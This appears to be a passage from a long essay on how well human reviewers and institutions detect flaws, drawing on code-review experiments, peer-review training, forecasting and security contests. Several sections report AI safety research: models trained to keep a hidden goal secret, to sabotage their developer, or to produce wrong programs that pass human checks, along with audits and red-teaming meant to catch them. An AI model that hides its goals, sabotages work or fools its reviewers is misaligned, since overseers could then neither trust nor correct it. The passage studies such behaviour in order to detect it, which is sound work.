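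A checker like this is useful to an institution because only about one in six of its alarms was false, and a person can usually confirm a wrong sum much faster than they can find it. But Bianchi and colleagues restricted it to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictions between the text and the tables. They told it not to comment on experimental design, where there is often no agreed answer to check against.

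### Doctors with and without reference materials

Short experiments often forbid books, databases and search engines, the most ordinary tools. Two studies by Microsoft give a rough idea of how much these tools matter in medicine. In both, doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues gave doctors difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and did not let them consult colleagues, books or the internet. The doctors were right about 20% of the time. Critics could fairly object that no doctor works like that. Microsoft AI describes a study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) in which generalist doctors had reference materials. On very hard cases from the same journal, they were right 36% of the time and Microsoft's AI system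 was right 83% of the time.

The gap between 20% and 36% fits the idea that the first study understated what doctors can do. But the figures come from separate studies, so differences in the doctors, case selection or scoring could explain part of the gap. Even if reference materials explained all of it, the doctors who had them were still wrong on nearly two-thirds of the hard cases. On more typical emergency cases, doctors with reference materials were right 47% of the time, and the AI system 80%.

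Like the non-experts who tried the GPQA questions, the doctors may often not have known what to look up. The medical tests have the same limit, because a doctor who doesn't think of a rare infection won't order the test that would reveal it.

Neither study measured review. The doctors had to find a diagnosis themselves. Checking one that an AI system has proposed could be easier, because the doctor would know what to look up, but it could also be riskier if the doctor looks only for supporting evidence. The doctors also worked without the specialists a hospital would normally call in for cases this hard, so the 36% doesn't measure what a hospital could achieve.

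### Flaws that no test can settle

Some flaws remain even when every calculation is correct and every test passes. An experiment on a teaching method may measure how well pupils remember facts when the school wanted to improve their reasoning. A company may accept a risk that it should have refused. In each case someone judged poorly, and there is no correct output to compare that judgement with.

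Tools can still help with parts of such a judgement. Engineers designing a water-treatment plant, for example, have to assume how fast the town will grow. They can run their simulation with several growth forecasts. If the plant copes under all of them, the reviewers don't need to agree on a forecast. If it copes under only one, the reviewers know that the growth assumption needs their attention, but they can't use the simulation to judge whether it is reasonable.

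The AI safety research that worries Bowkis and colleagues has the same problem, because running an honesty test another thousand times won't show whether honesty is a good enough stand-in for safety. The town's growth will eventually show whether the forecast for the treatment plant was too low. But by then the plant may have been running for ten years, and the people who approved it may never hear how their forecast turned out.

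## Do reviewers get better with instruction, training and feedback?

More time, colleagues and tools don't change a reviewer's own skill much. Institutions can also try to improve that skill by telling reviewers what kind of flaw to look for, training them and showing them what they missed. Participants in short review studies get little of this beyond a few practice items.

Of instruction, training and feedback, instruction is the easiest to provide, but it only helps reviewers who would recognise the flaw once they looked for it. Training can teach reviewers the knowledge they lack. Feedback on past misses can also show that the instructions and training focus on the wrong flaws.

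### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, mostly working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. When a database operation failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

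One group got no special instructions. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security problems, and also gave two of these groups a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, some irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven, all relevant.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
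| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the instruction raised the detection rate for the two flaws combined from 12% to about 54%, a little over four times as high. That is a very large gain for one extra instruction. The paper reports that reviewers became eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed), which makes the effect sound larger than it was.

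Many of the uninstructed reviewers said they had been thinking about other things, such as whether the code was well organised. One had assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake.

The checklists brought no significant further gain, although both had items that pointed to the planted flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and 32 of the 76 people with a checklist said it helped. But a checklist can't do much for a reviewer who answers its questions incorrectly. One participant had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice.

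The experiment does not show what else the instruction did. Braz and colleagues did not report how often reviewers raised false alarms, and they planted no other flaws in the code that a reviewer focused on security might have missed.

### A warning without the details

An earlier experiment gives some idea of what happens when reviewers know that something is wrong but not what. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code came in two versions, each with one planted vulnerability. One version pasted whatever the user typed into a database command, so an attacker could enter their own commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The other version accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which let users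 gain something they shouldn't.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which kind, and invited those who hadn't found it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Found in the first review | Found after the warning, among those who had missed it | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
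| Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The warning seems to have worked well for the textbook flaw. Most of those who found it on the second look said they had needed a reminder to think about security. For the negative number, reviewers did worse on the second look than on the first, even though they now knew there was something to find. If the misses had been random, reviewers should have caught at least 21% of them on the second look, so most were probably systematic.

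The comparison has weaknesses. Everyone who looked again had received the warning, so some of the 20 late finds might have come from the second look alone. Some participants also thought that a different bug they had already found was the vulnerability, and they may not have searched hard.

The researchers had planted that other bug, an ordinary programming mistake, to check that people were trying. About half the participants found it in the first review, and nobody found it in the second. Finding it had no clear link with finding the vulnerability, so several dozen of the people in the second review had probably missed it in the same code the first time. A warning about security may have led them to ignore everything else. An institution that tells its reviewers to concentrate on one type of flaw should probably have someone else look for the rest.

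### Training journal reviewers

Instruction can't help much with flaws that reviewers don't know how to recognise, and training is the obvious remedy. The best evidence on training comes from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, which tested it on its own referees. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of medical trials. About 600 referees agreed to take part and had three weeks to review each paper.

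The researchers randomly assigned the referees to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what the journal's editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised trial. Before any training, referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, according to a second report on this experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008).

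| Paper | No training | Face-to-face training | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 of 9 | 2.96 of 9 | 3.14 of 9 |
| Third, about six months later | 2.71 of 9 | 3.18 of 9 | 3.37 of 9 |

Training helped referees find nearly one more major error per paper, but they still missed about six out of nine. By the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained referees had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the referees' earlier scores and for the number of comparisons.

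The trained referees found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because the untrained ones improved by more, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the training had worn off. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviews ten trials, including one of error detection that appears to be the *BMJ*'s. It combines the two trained groups and puts their advantage at 0.55 errors, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9, so a small lasting benefit is quite possible. Cochrane concludes that training may make little or no difference to the overall quality of reviews, though it has little confidence in most of the evidence.

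Counting errors may also be a strict test, because a referee who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for a third. All three papers deserved rejection, and 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejecting the second one, compared with 76% of the untrained group. The difference was just as large on the third paper. If an institution only needs to know whether to approve a piece of work, the recommendation may matter more than the number of errors found. But the trial included no sound papers, so the training may just have made referees harsher.

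A day is also very little training. Schroter and colleagues mention observational research in which referees with extended training in statistics and epidemiology wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may differ in other ways, but the finding is plausible, since a referee who understands randomisation can work out why an unfamiliar method of assigning patients is biased. An institution can hire people with years of such training, for which a short course is a poor substitute.

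### When practice produces skill

Experienced reviewers have usually learned most of what they know on the job. Two groups of psychologists long disagreed about whether years of practice make someone's judgement reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who can tell that a building is about to collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

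They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the person needs an adequate opportunity to learn those signs. Learning them depends on feedback, which Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say must be immediate and accurate. They add that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

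Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions fairly well. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They then learned from the test whether they had been right. Researchers interviewed the nurses about particular cases, identified the signs they were using and turned these into a course for new nurses.

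Kahneman's own early work was much less regular. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have learned anything from experience.

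These conditions apply to judgements that rest on recognition, such as a feeling that a design looks wrong. A reviewer doesn't need years of feedback to recalculate a column of figures correctly. But reviewers can't recalculate everything, and they rely on experience to decide what to check.

Journal referees get plenty of practice but little feedback. A referee who recommends a flawed paper may never hear about the flaw. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* (2014) cites evidence that referees' performance declines over time, though causes other than the lack of feedback, such as a growing workload, could explain the decline.

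Schroter and colleagues note that written feedback from editors did not improve reviews in earlier studies. Those studies were small, and in one of them, listed in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), the researchers could analyse the results of only 35 referees. The feedback also concerned the quality of the review as a whole. Referees could learn from a low rating that an editor was dissatisfied, but not that they had overlooked a biased method of assigning patients.

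### Forecasters, who always get an answer

Forecasting tournaments show what people can do when feedback is much better. From 2011 to 2013, a US intelligence research agency ran a contest in which research teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments by the winning team, which recruited more than 2,000 people in the first year. The recruits gave probabilities for events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update them until the question closed.

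The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

The researchers gave some forecasters, chosen at random, about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. For the second year, they put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into elite teams. These are average scores from the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period each question was open.

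| Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.39 |
| Alone, with training | 0.36 |
| In a team, no training | 0.32 |
| In a team, with training | 0.28 |
| Elite teams | 0.19 |

Less than an hour of training improved forecasts for most of a year, and teamwork helped more than training did. The elite teams did best by a wide margin, but the researchers had chosen their members for past success, so their score can't be used to tell how much came from working together. Their success was not just luck, because the best forecasters did not fall back towards the average in the second year.

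All the forecasters could see their own scores, so the experiments don't show what scoring added. Regular scores may help explain why a short course had a more obvious lasting effect here than at the *BMJ*, as forecasters could apply its lessons to dozens of questions and see how they had done. But the two studies differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

Reviewers could not expect the same results, because forecasting is easier to learn from. A forecaster starts with a precise question, while a reviewer has to work out which questions to ask about a design. Every question in the tournament also closed on a known date, after 102 days on average. Even forecasters who had been confidently wrong then learned the answer, whereas a reviewer who approves a flawed design may never learn about the flaw.

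### The misses an institution never hears about

An institution learns about a miss only if the flaw surfaces. Some surface quickly, as when a program crashes on its first day. Others take years, and by then the reviewers may have moved on and nobody may remember why they approved the work. Many never surface, because the damage looks like bad luck or is too gradual to notice. A pricing formula that loses a company 1% of its revenue might go unnoticed for as long as the company uses it.

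This gap slows reviewers' learning and also skews it towards the flaws that surface. Suppose that each year's work contains 50 loud flaws, which always surface if reviewers miss them, and 50 quiet ones, which surface only one time in ten. In the first year, reviewers catch 30 of each. About 22 of the flaws they missed then surface, 20 loud and 2 quiet. After studying these, reviewers catch 45 of the loud flaws the next year but still only 30 of the quiet ones.

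| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 60 | 75 |
| Misses that surface | 22 | 7 |
| Misses that stay hidden | 18 | 18 |
| Detection rate according to the institution's records | 73% | 91% |
| True detection rate | 60% | 75% |

The reviewers have improved, with misses falling from 40 to 25. But the institution's records would show a fall of two-thirds, and 20 of the 25 remaining misses are quiet flaws. Managers who trust the records may well decide that review is good enough, or even that they can cut it.

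Reviewers also get poor feedback on false alarms. If they reject a sound design because of a flaw that isn't there, the institution seldom builds the design to test the objection, so reviewers can go on objecting to the same harmless feature for years.

An institution can give its reviewers better feedback. It can trace escaped flaws back to the reviews that passed them, or follow up a sample of approved work whether or not anyone has complained about it. It can also plant flaws in practice material and tell reviewers immediately which ones they missed. This gives them feedback nearly as good as a forecaster's, and frequent practice may also help people who miss flaws because they rarely see any. However, the practice material can only include planted flaws that someone has already thought of.

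### Recurring flaws and new ones

Learning helps most with recurring types of flaw. Once an institution has recognised a type, it can pass the lesson on to reviewers who have never made the mistake themselves, as the bank did with its emails and the hospital researchers did with their course. Braz's results suggest that even a short instruction can be very effective when reviewers have the knowledge to follow it. A short review study with newly recruited participants leaves out most of this accumulated knowledge, so it probably understates how many recurring flaws a well-run institution would catch.

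An institution facing a new type of flaw has no past cases to learn from and can't tell its reviewers what to look for. Knowledge of similar flaws may not help much either. The two vulnerabilities in the 2021 experiment had the same underlying cause, a failure to check what the user typed, and much the same remedy. Yet 65% of reviewers found the textbook version at the first attempt and only 21% found the other. Braz and colleagues did not train people on one flaw and then test them on the other, but their results are indirect evidence that many reviewers learn to recognise particular examples rather than the principle behind them.

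What reviewers learn from one AI model's errors may not help them with the next model. Wen's reviewers easily spotted the mistake in the original model's cinema program but missed the one in the trained model's. A year spent studying the original model's errors would have prepared reviewers well for the first program but perhaps not at all for the second. An institution that switches to a new AI model every few months may have to repeat part of its learning each time, and feedback on the old model's less obvious flaws may arrive after the institution has stopped using it.

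## What do well-equipped teams and institutions catch and miss?

An institution would normally use time, colleagues, tools and experience together, and the combination may achieve more than each does separately. A specialist's suspicion about a pump becomes much more useful when a colleague has a simulator and a free week to test it. Researchers again need work with known flaws to measure what such combinations catch, and a few organisations have set up large tests of this kind.

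### Finding a hidden goal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of human researchers to identify it. They call this an auditing game. Like a short review study, it has a known answer, but the auditors do an open-ended investigation instead of giving a quick verdict.

Such games are hard to repeat with people, because auditors who have played once know the answer and there are too few experts to recruit a fresh group each time. In a July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game. An agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran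 many in parallel and then combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling more than tripled the success rate, but it probably helped less than the formula for independent reviewers predicts. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time, and the researchers presumably ran more than four. The agents may have kept making the same wrong guesses, or the combining step may have passed over some correct ones, much as Lucent's meetings may have rejected real defects.

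Access to the training data search and the interpretability tools was also key to winning, and an outside institution that could only chat with a model would have neither. The exact percentages are less reliable because the researchers developed the agents on the same game they used to test them. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so they are an imperfect guide to what a human team could do.

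Two other Anthropic agents show similar limits. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Its failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which suggests they were largely systematic. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected.

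Giving an auditor more tools can make the audit worse. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Tools that helped with the easy models often made the agent do worse on the harder ones. Sometimes the agent found useful evidence with a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Human teams can have the same problem when a new instrument gives them more output than they can interpret.

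A smaller test came closer to an institution's normal procedure. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would expose a model trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models. Including harmless models made this a better test than many, because an auditor who flagged everything would have failed it. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and there were only three of them. An audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

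### Sixty-three planted flaws

In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a much larger test. Seven teams had built systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%. In the semifinal a year earlier, which had different rules and more teams, the rate was 37%. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final, which would have made the rate 77%, but later corrected the total.

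Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the systems' code and records after the competition. They also ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs in a laboratory to see how many of the flaws could be found only with more advanced methods.

| Method | Planted flaws found | Share of all 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing alone, in the laboratory | 34 | 54% |
| The winning team's system | at most 43 | at most 68% |
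| All seven systems together | 54 | 86% |

The winner's figure is an upper limit because its 43 accepted proofs may contain flaws that nobody planted. Nine planted flaws escaped all seven systems. Judging by the number of proofs each system submitted, only one or two would have done so if the systems had missed flaws independently.

The overall rate probably overstates what the systems can do, too. More than half of the planted flaws were easy enough for fuzzing alone to find, and the organisers had made some of them easy on purpose to test repairs. But the systems also found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, mostly where they knew which part of the code had recently changed. An institution that reviews each change as it comes in has the same advantage over one that has to search a whole program.

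Many of the individual systems' misses had little to do with skill. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems partway through the contest. The winning system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away valid evidence. Some systems also treated five flaws in a single function, which differed only in their line numbers, as duplicates.

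Human institutions lose track of flaws in similar ways, for example when a clerk merges two complaints that look alike. Money and expertise don't prevent this unless somebody checks that the review process is working. A short review study hardly measures these losses, because one person reviewing one document isn't part of a larger process that could fail. In this respect, such studies may overstate what a large organisation catches.

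No system found certain other flaws. Two of them required an input scrambled or encrypted in several steps, and the language models made mistakes in those steps. In one document-reading program, an easily triggered flaw kept causing a freeze before the fuzzers could reach deeper flaws.

The contest also tested whether the systems could judge reports of suspected flaws. The organisers sent them 13 reports, of which eight described real flaws and five were false. One system judged 10 correctly and another nine, compared with the eight a reviewer would get by approving every report.

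### Experts who checked the repairs

In Zhang and colleagues' study, human experts caught flaws that automatic checks missed. The researchers used two AI coding tools, running on a language model from early 2025, to repair the planted flaws. The tools produced 110 repairs that passed every automatic check, meaning that the program still built, the known attack no longer worked and the project's own tests gave the right results.

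Two security experts then examined the repairs and rejected 46 of them, or 42%. Some repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause. One was meant to make unpacking archives safe but also changed where harmless links inside them pointed. The review took about two weeks of one person's time, or roughly 45 minutes per repair. That is several times as long as Wen's programmers had, and the experts already knew what each repair was meant to do.

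The teams' own systems did better than the two tools. About 16 to 21% of the repairs submitted by the more accurate systems were wrong. These systems typically tested a repair against several attacks, fuzzed the repaired program or had a language model criticise the result. The experiment shows that expert review adds a lot to testing, but it doesn't show that expert review catches everything, because nobody knows how many bad repairs the experts accepted.

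### Flaws that survived for decades

The seven systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA initially reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Real flaws in established software are a harder test than planted ones, because everyone who looked before missed them.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found many such flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

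The flaw was in code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. When the other computer reported receiving a range of bytes, the code checked the end of the range but not its start. This was normally harmless, but the code could crash elsewhere if the start was both below one number and above another, higher one. Computers store these numbers in a limited space, so the numbers wrap around like an old car's mileage counter. An attacker could therefore make both comparisons come out true by choosing a start about two billion away from the real values.

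A reviewer could reasonably have judged each of these pieces of code safe. Finding the flaw meant connecting a missing check with an apparently impossible condition and a quirk of computer arithmetic. Patience alone was not enough, and another reviewer with the same habits would probably have missed it too.

Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many video services use to process files. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and used 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this caused no trouble. But if an attacker built a frame with 65,536 slices, FFmpeg would confuse a real slice with an empty space and write data in the wrong place. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated videos, but a random file would almost never contain such a frame.

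The search was cheap for an institution. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The researchers pointed each run at a different file so that the model would not keep finding the same flaws.

Confirming the findings was easier than usual because a program can detect most memory errors automatically. Human specialists also checked reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Repairs were much slower, and maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when the announcement came out. An institution that gets much better at finding flaws may be unable to deal with them all.

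### A better tool or a bigger search?

These discoveries could mean that the new model was much better at finding flaws, or that Anthropic had paid for a much larger search. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and concludes that the model was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain.

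Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations reported and found that the count in May 2026, the month after the announcement, was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models, so spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. AISLE, a security company, says that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's claim doesn't settle the matter either.

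The data-transfer program curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

That may be the right explanation. If so, institutions can use persistent review to bring a program close to the limit of what current tools can find. But the same result would appear if curl still had flaws that all of these tools systematically miss. OpenBSD also looked well reviewed before a 27-year-old flaw turned up in it.

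Flaws commonly survive for years, though rarely for decades. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting company GitHub, estimates that flaws in open-source packages typically go undetected for about four years. The estimate is probably too high, because security notices often list every earlier version of a package as affected, even if the flaw first appeared in a recent one.

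*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) gives a range instead. The researchers traced 549 flaws that Google had patched in Android, its phone software, back to when programmers first added the affected lines. They estimated that the flaws had been there for an average of between 883 and 1,350 days, or about two and a half to nearly four years. Both studies include only flaws that someone found, so the true average could be much longer if it included those still hidden.

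### What reviewers caught in Chromium OS

Lists of long-lived flaws leave out the flaws that reviewers catch. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied reviews of Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. Other programmers must approve every change to Chromium OS. The researchers compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contributed to one.

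| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a storage area | 65 | 17 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control over who can do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers did well when a few lines of code were enough to show the problem. They mostly missed flaws they could recognise only by running the program or by understanding how distant parts work together. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is of this kind. The reviewers in Braz's study also did poorly at spotting unchecked input when it didn't look like the textbook example.

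We can't calculate a detection rate from the totals, because Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed flaws separately and by different methods. The differences between types are more informative, but they depend on how missed flaws are later found. Fuzzers are good at exposing programs that use memory after releasing it, so such flaws may be overrepresented among the known misses. A type that no later test detects would hardly appear in the right-hand column.

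Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers more often caught the flaw when the review took longer, when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when the change was meant to fix a bug. They caught it less often when the change was spread over many folders. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were also less likely to catch it, perhaps because they were tired or in a hurry. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

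This pattern fits the experimental evidence fairly well, including the Lucent experiment, in which four reviewers found no more flaws than two did. But nobody assigned reviewers or deadlines at random here. A project may assign more reviewers to risky changes, which would hide a benefit from the extra reviewers. Review time was also counted from start to finish, so it includes days when the change sat in a queue. And a review takes longer when someone finds a flaw, because the author has to fix it.

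### A backdoor that review did not catch

The flaws in Chromium OS were mostly accidents, but someone designed the flaw in xz Utils to get past reviewers. xz Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A person using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, this person released a version with a backdoor that would have let anyone holding a secret key run commands on affected machines.

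Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor in March while measuring the performance of a database. He noticed that remote logins on his test machine were using too much computing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He followed these clues to xz and published a warning about five weeks after the first compromised release, before the backdoor had reached most stable versions of Linux.

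Reading the public source code more carefully would not have helped reviewers much. The attacker had disguised most of the malicious code as test files and included the script that activated it only in the packaged release. The attacker deliberately did much the same thing as Wen's trained model, which produced wrong programs that passed the checks people usually make.

Review failed in this case, but the wider community of programmers partly succeeded. The backdoor was found within about five weeks, while ordinary flaws survive for years. Freund had enough experience to know that a delay was odd, the tools to trace it to its source, and the freedom to spend time on it. But no institution had assigned him to look, and he might have missed a slightly faster backdoor. Nobody knows how many similar attacks remain undiscovered.

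### Two experts and an AI's proof

In October 2026, two experts published an improved version of a proof that an AI model had produced. The proof concerns 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster, and had based many other results on this assumption.

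*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), disproves the assumption by reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. It also disproves a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, by reducing the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

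The experts could not have confirmed this by timing the method on a computer. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and any small inefficiency in the program would hide the difference, so they had to understand the argument. Simplifying and extending a proof is much stronger evidence of understanding than approving it, since a reviewer can approve a proof without following every step.

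Researchers had relied on the assumption for years without disproving it, so the case suggests that experts can check work their field had been unable to produce, at least under good conditions. Conditions in mathematics are very good because the claim is precise, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps, and a result this important attracts the best specialists in the field. An AI system's plan for a water-treatment plant would get less attention and less specialised reviewers, and much of it would rest on assumptions that no proof can establish.

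### Why the records mislead

These cases don't show how often institutions catch flaws, because public records mainly list the flaws that institutions missed and someone later found. Suppose one institution catches 950 of 1,000 flaws and another catches 50 of 100. Both miss 50, so if those are later found at the same rate, the two institutions' records will show the same number of failures, even though the first caught 95% of the flaws and the second caught 50%.

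Catches leave few traces because the author simply corrects the mistake a reviewer points out. In the Chromium OS study, the project's bug tracker already listed the flaws that reviewers had missed. To find the ones they had caught, the researchers had to search 404,878 reviews for comments with any of 105 security-related words, discard the irrelevant ones and closely read the remaining 1,337. Most institutions never do this, and even this search would miss a comment like "are you sure about this line?" because it contains none of those words.

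Collecting more stories of review failing or succeeding won't produce a detection rate, because published successes are just as selective as famous failures. Optimists can fairly object that the famous failures make review look worse than it is. But Anthropic also chose which of Mythos Preview's findings to describe in detail, and mathematicians have little reason to announce that they checked an AI's proof and learned nothing.

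### How an institution could measure its own detection rate

An institution can measure its detection rate directly by planting flaws in its own work and counting how many its normal process catches. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a version that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2026 for companies whose AI systems do much of their research, which they call oversight red-teaming. A company directs an AI system to undermine the research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, and checks whether its normal oversight would detect this.

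Planted flaws can also be used to estimate how many natural ones got through. If reviewers catch the same share of both, then

total natural flaws ≈ natural flaws found × (flaws planted ÷ planted flaws found)

Suppose an institution plants 50 flaws, and its reviewers find 30 of them along with 90 natural ones. If they catch natural flaws at the same 60% rate, there were probably about 150, of which 60 escaped. But natural flaws may be harder to find. If reviewers catch only 45% of them, there were 200 and 110 escaped, so a modest difference in difficulty nearly doubles the number that escaped.

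The test also has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted flaws, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. The institution would also need a reliable record of every planted flaw so that it could remove them all before anyone used the work, and DARPA's miscount suggests that keeping such a record is harder than it sounds.

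Chan and colleagues also propose tracing defects back to the reviews that passed them. The institution would record how much scrutiny the work had received from people and automatic checkers, how serious the defect was and how long it took to surface. Unlike planting flaws, this method uses natural ones, and it can show which part of the process failed. If most escaped flaws had passed through the same rushed approval step, managers would know what to fix. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the results come late, which may mean years after the reviews.

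Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to give an earlier warning. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood an important part of the work, development of that part would stop until somebody did. A team that understands a design well can still overlook a flaw in it, so the audits don't measure detection directly. But people who can't explain a design are unlikely to find its subtle flaws, and an audit can reveal within days that they can't explain it.

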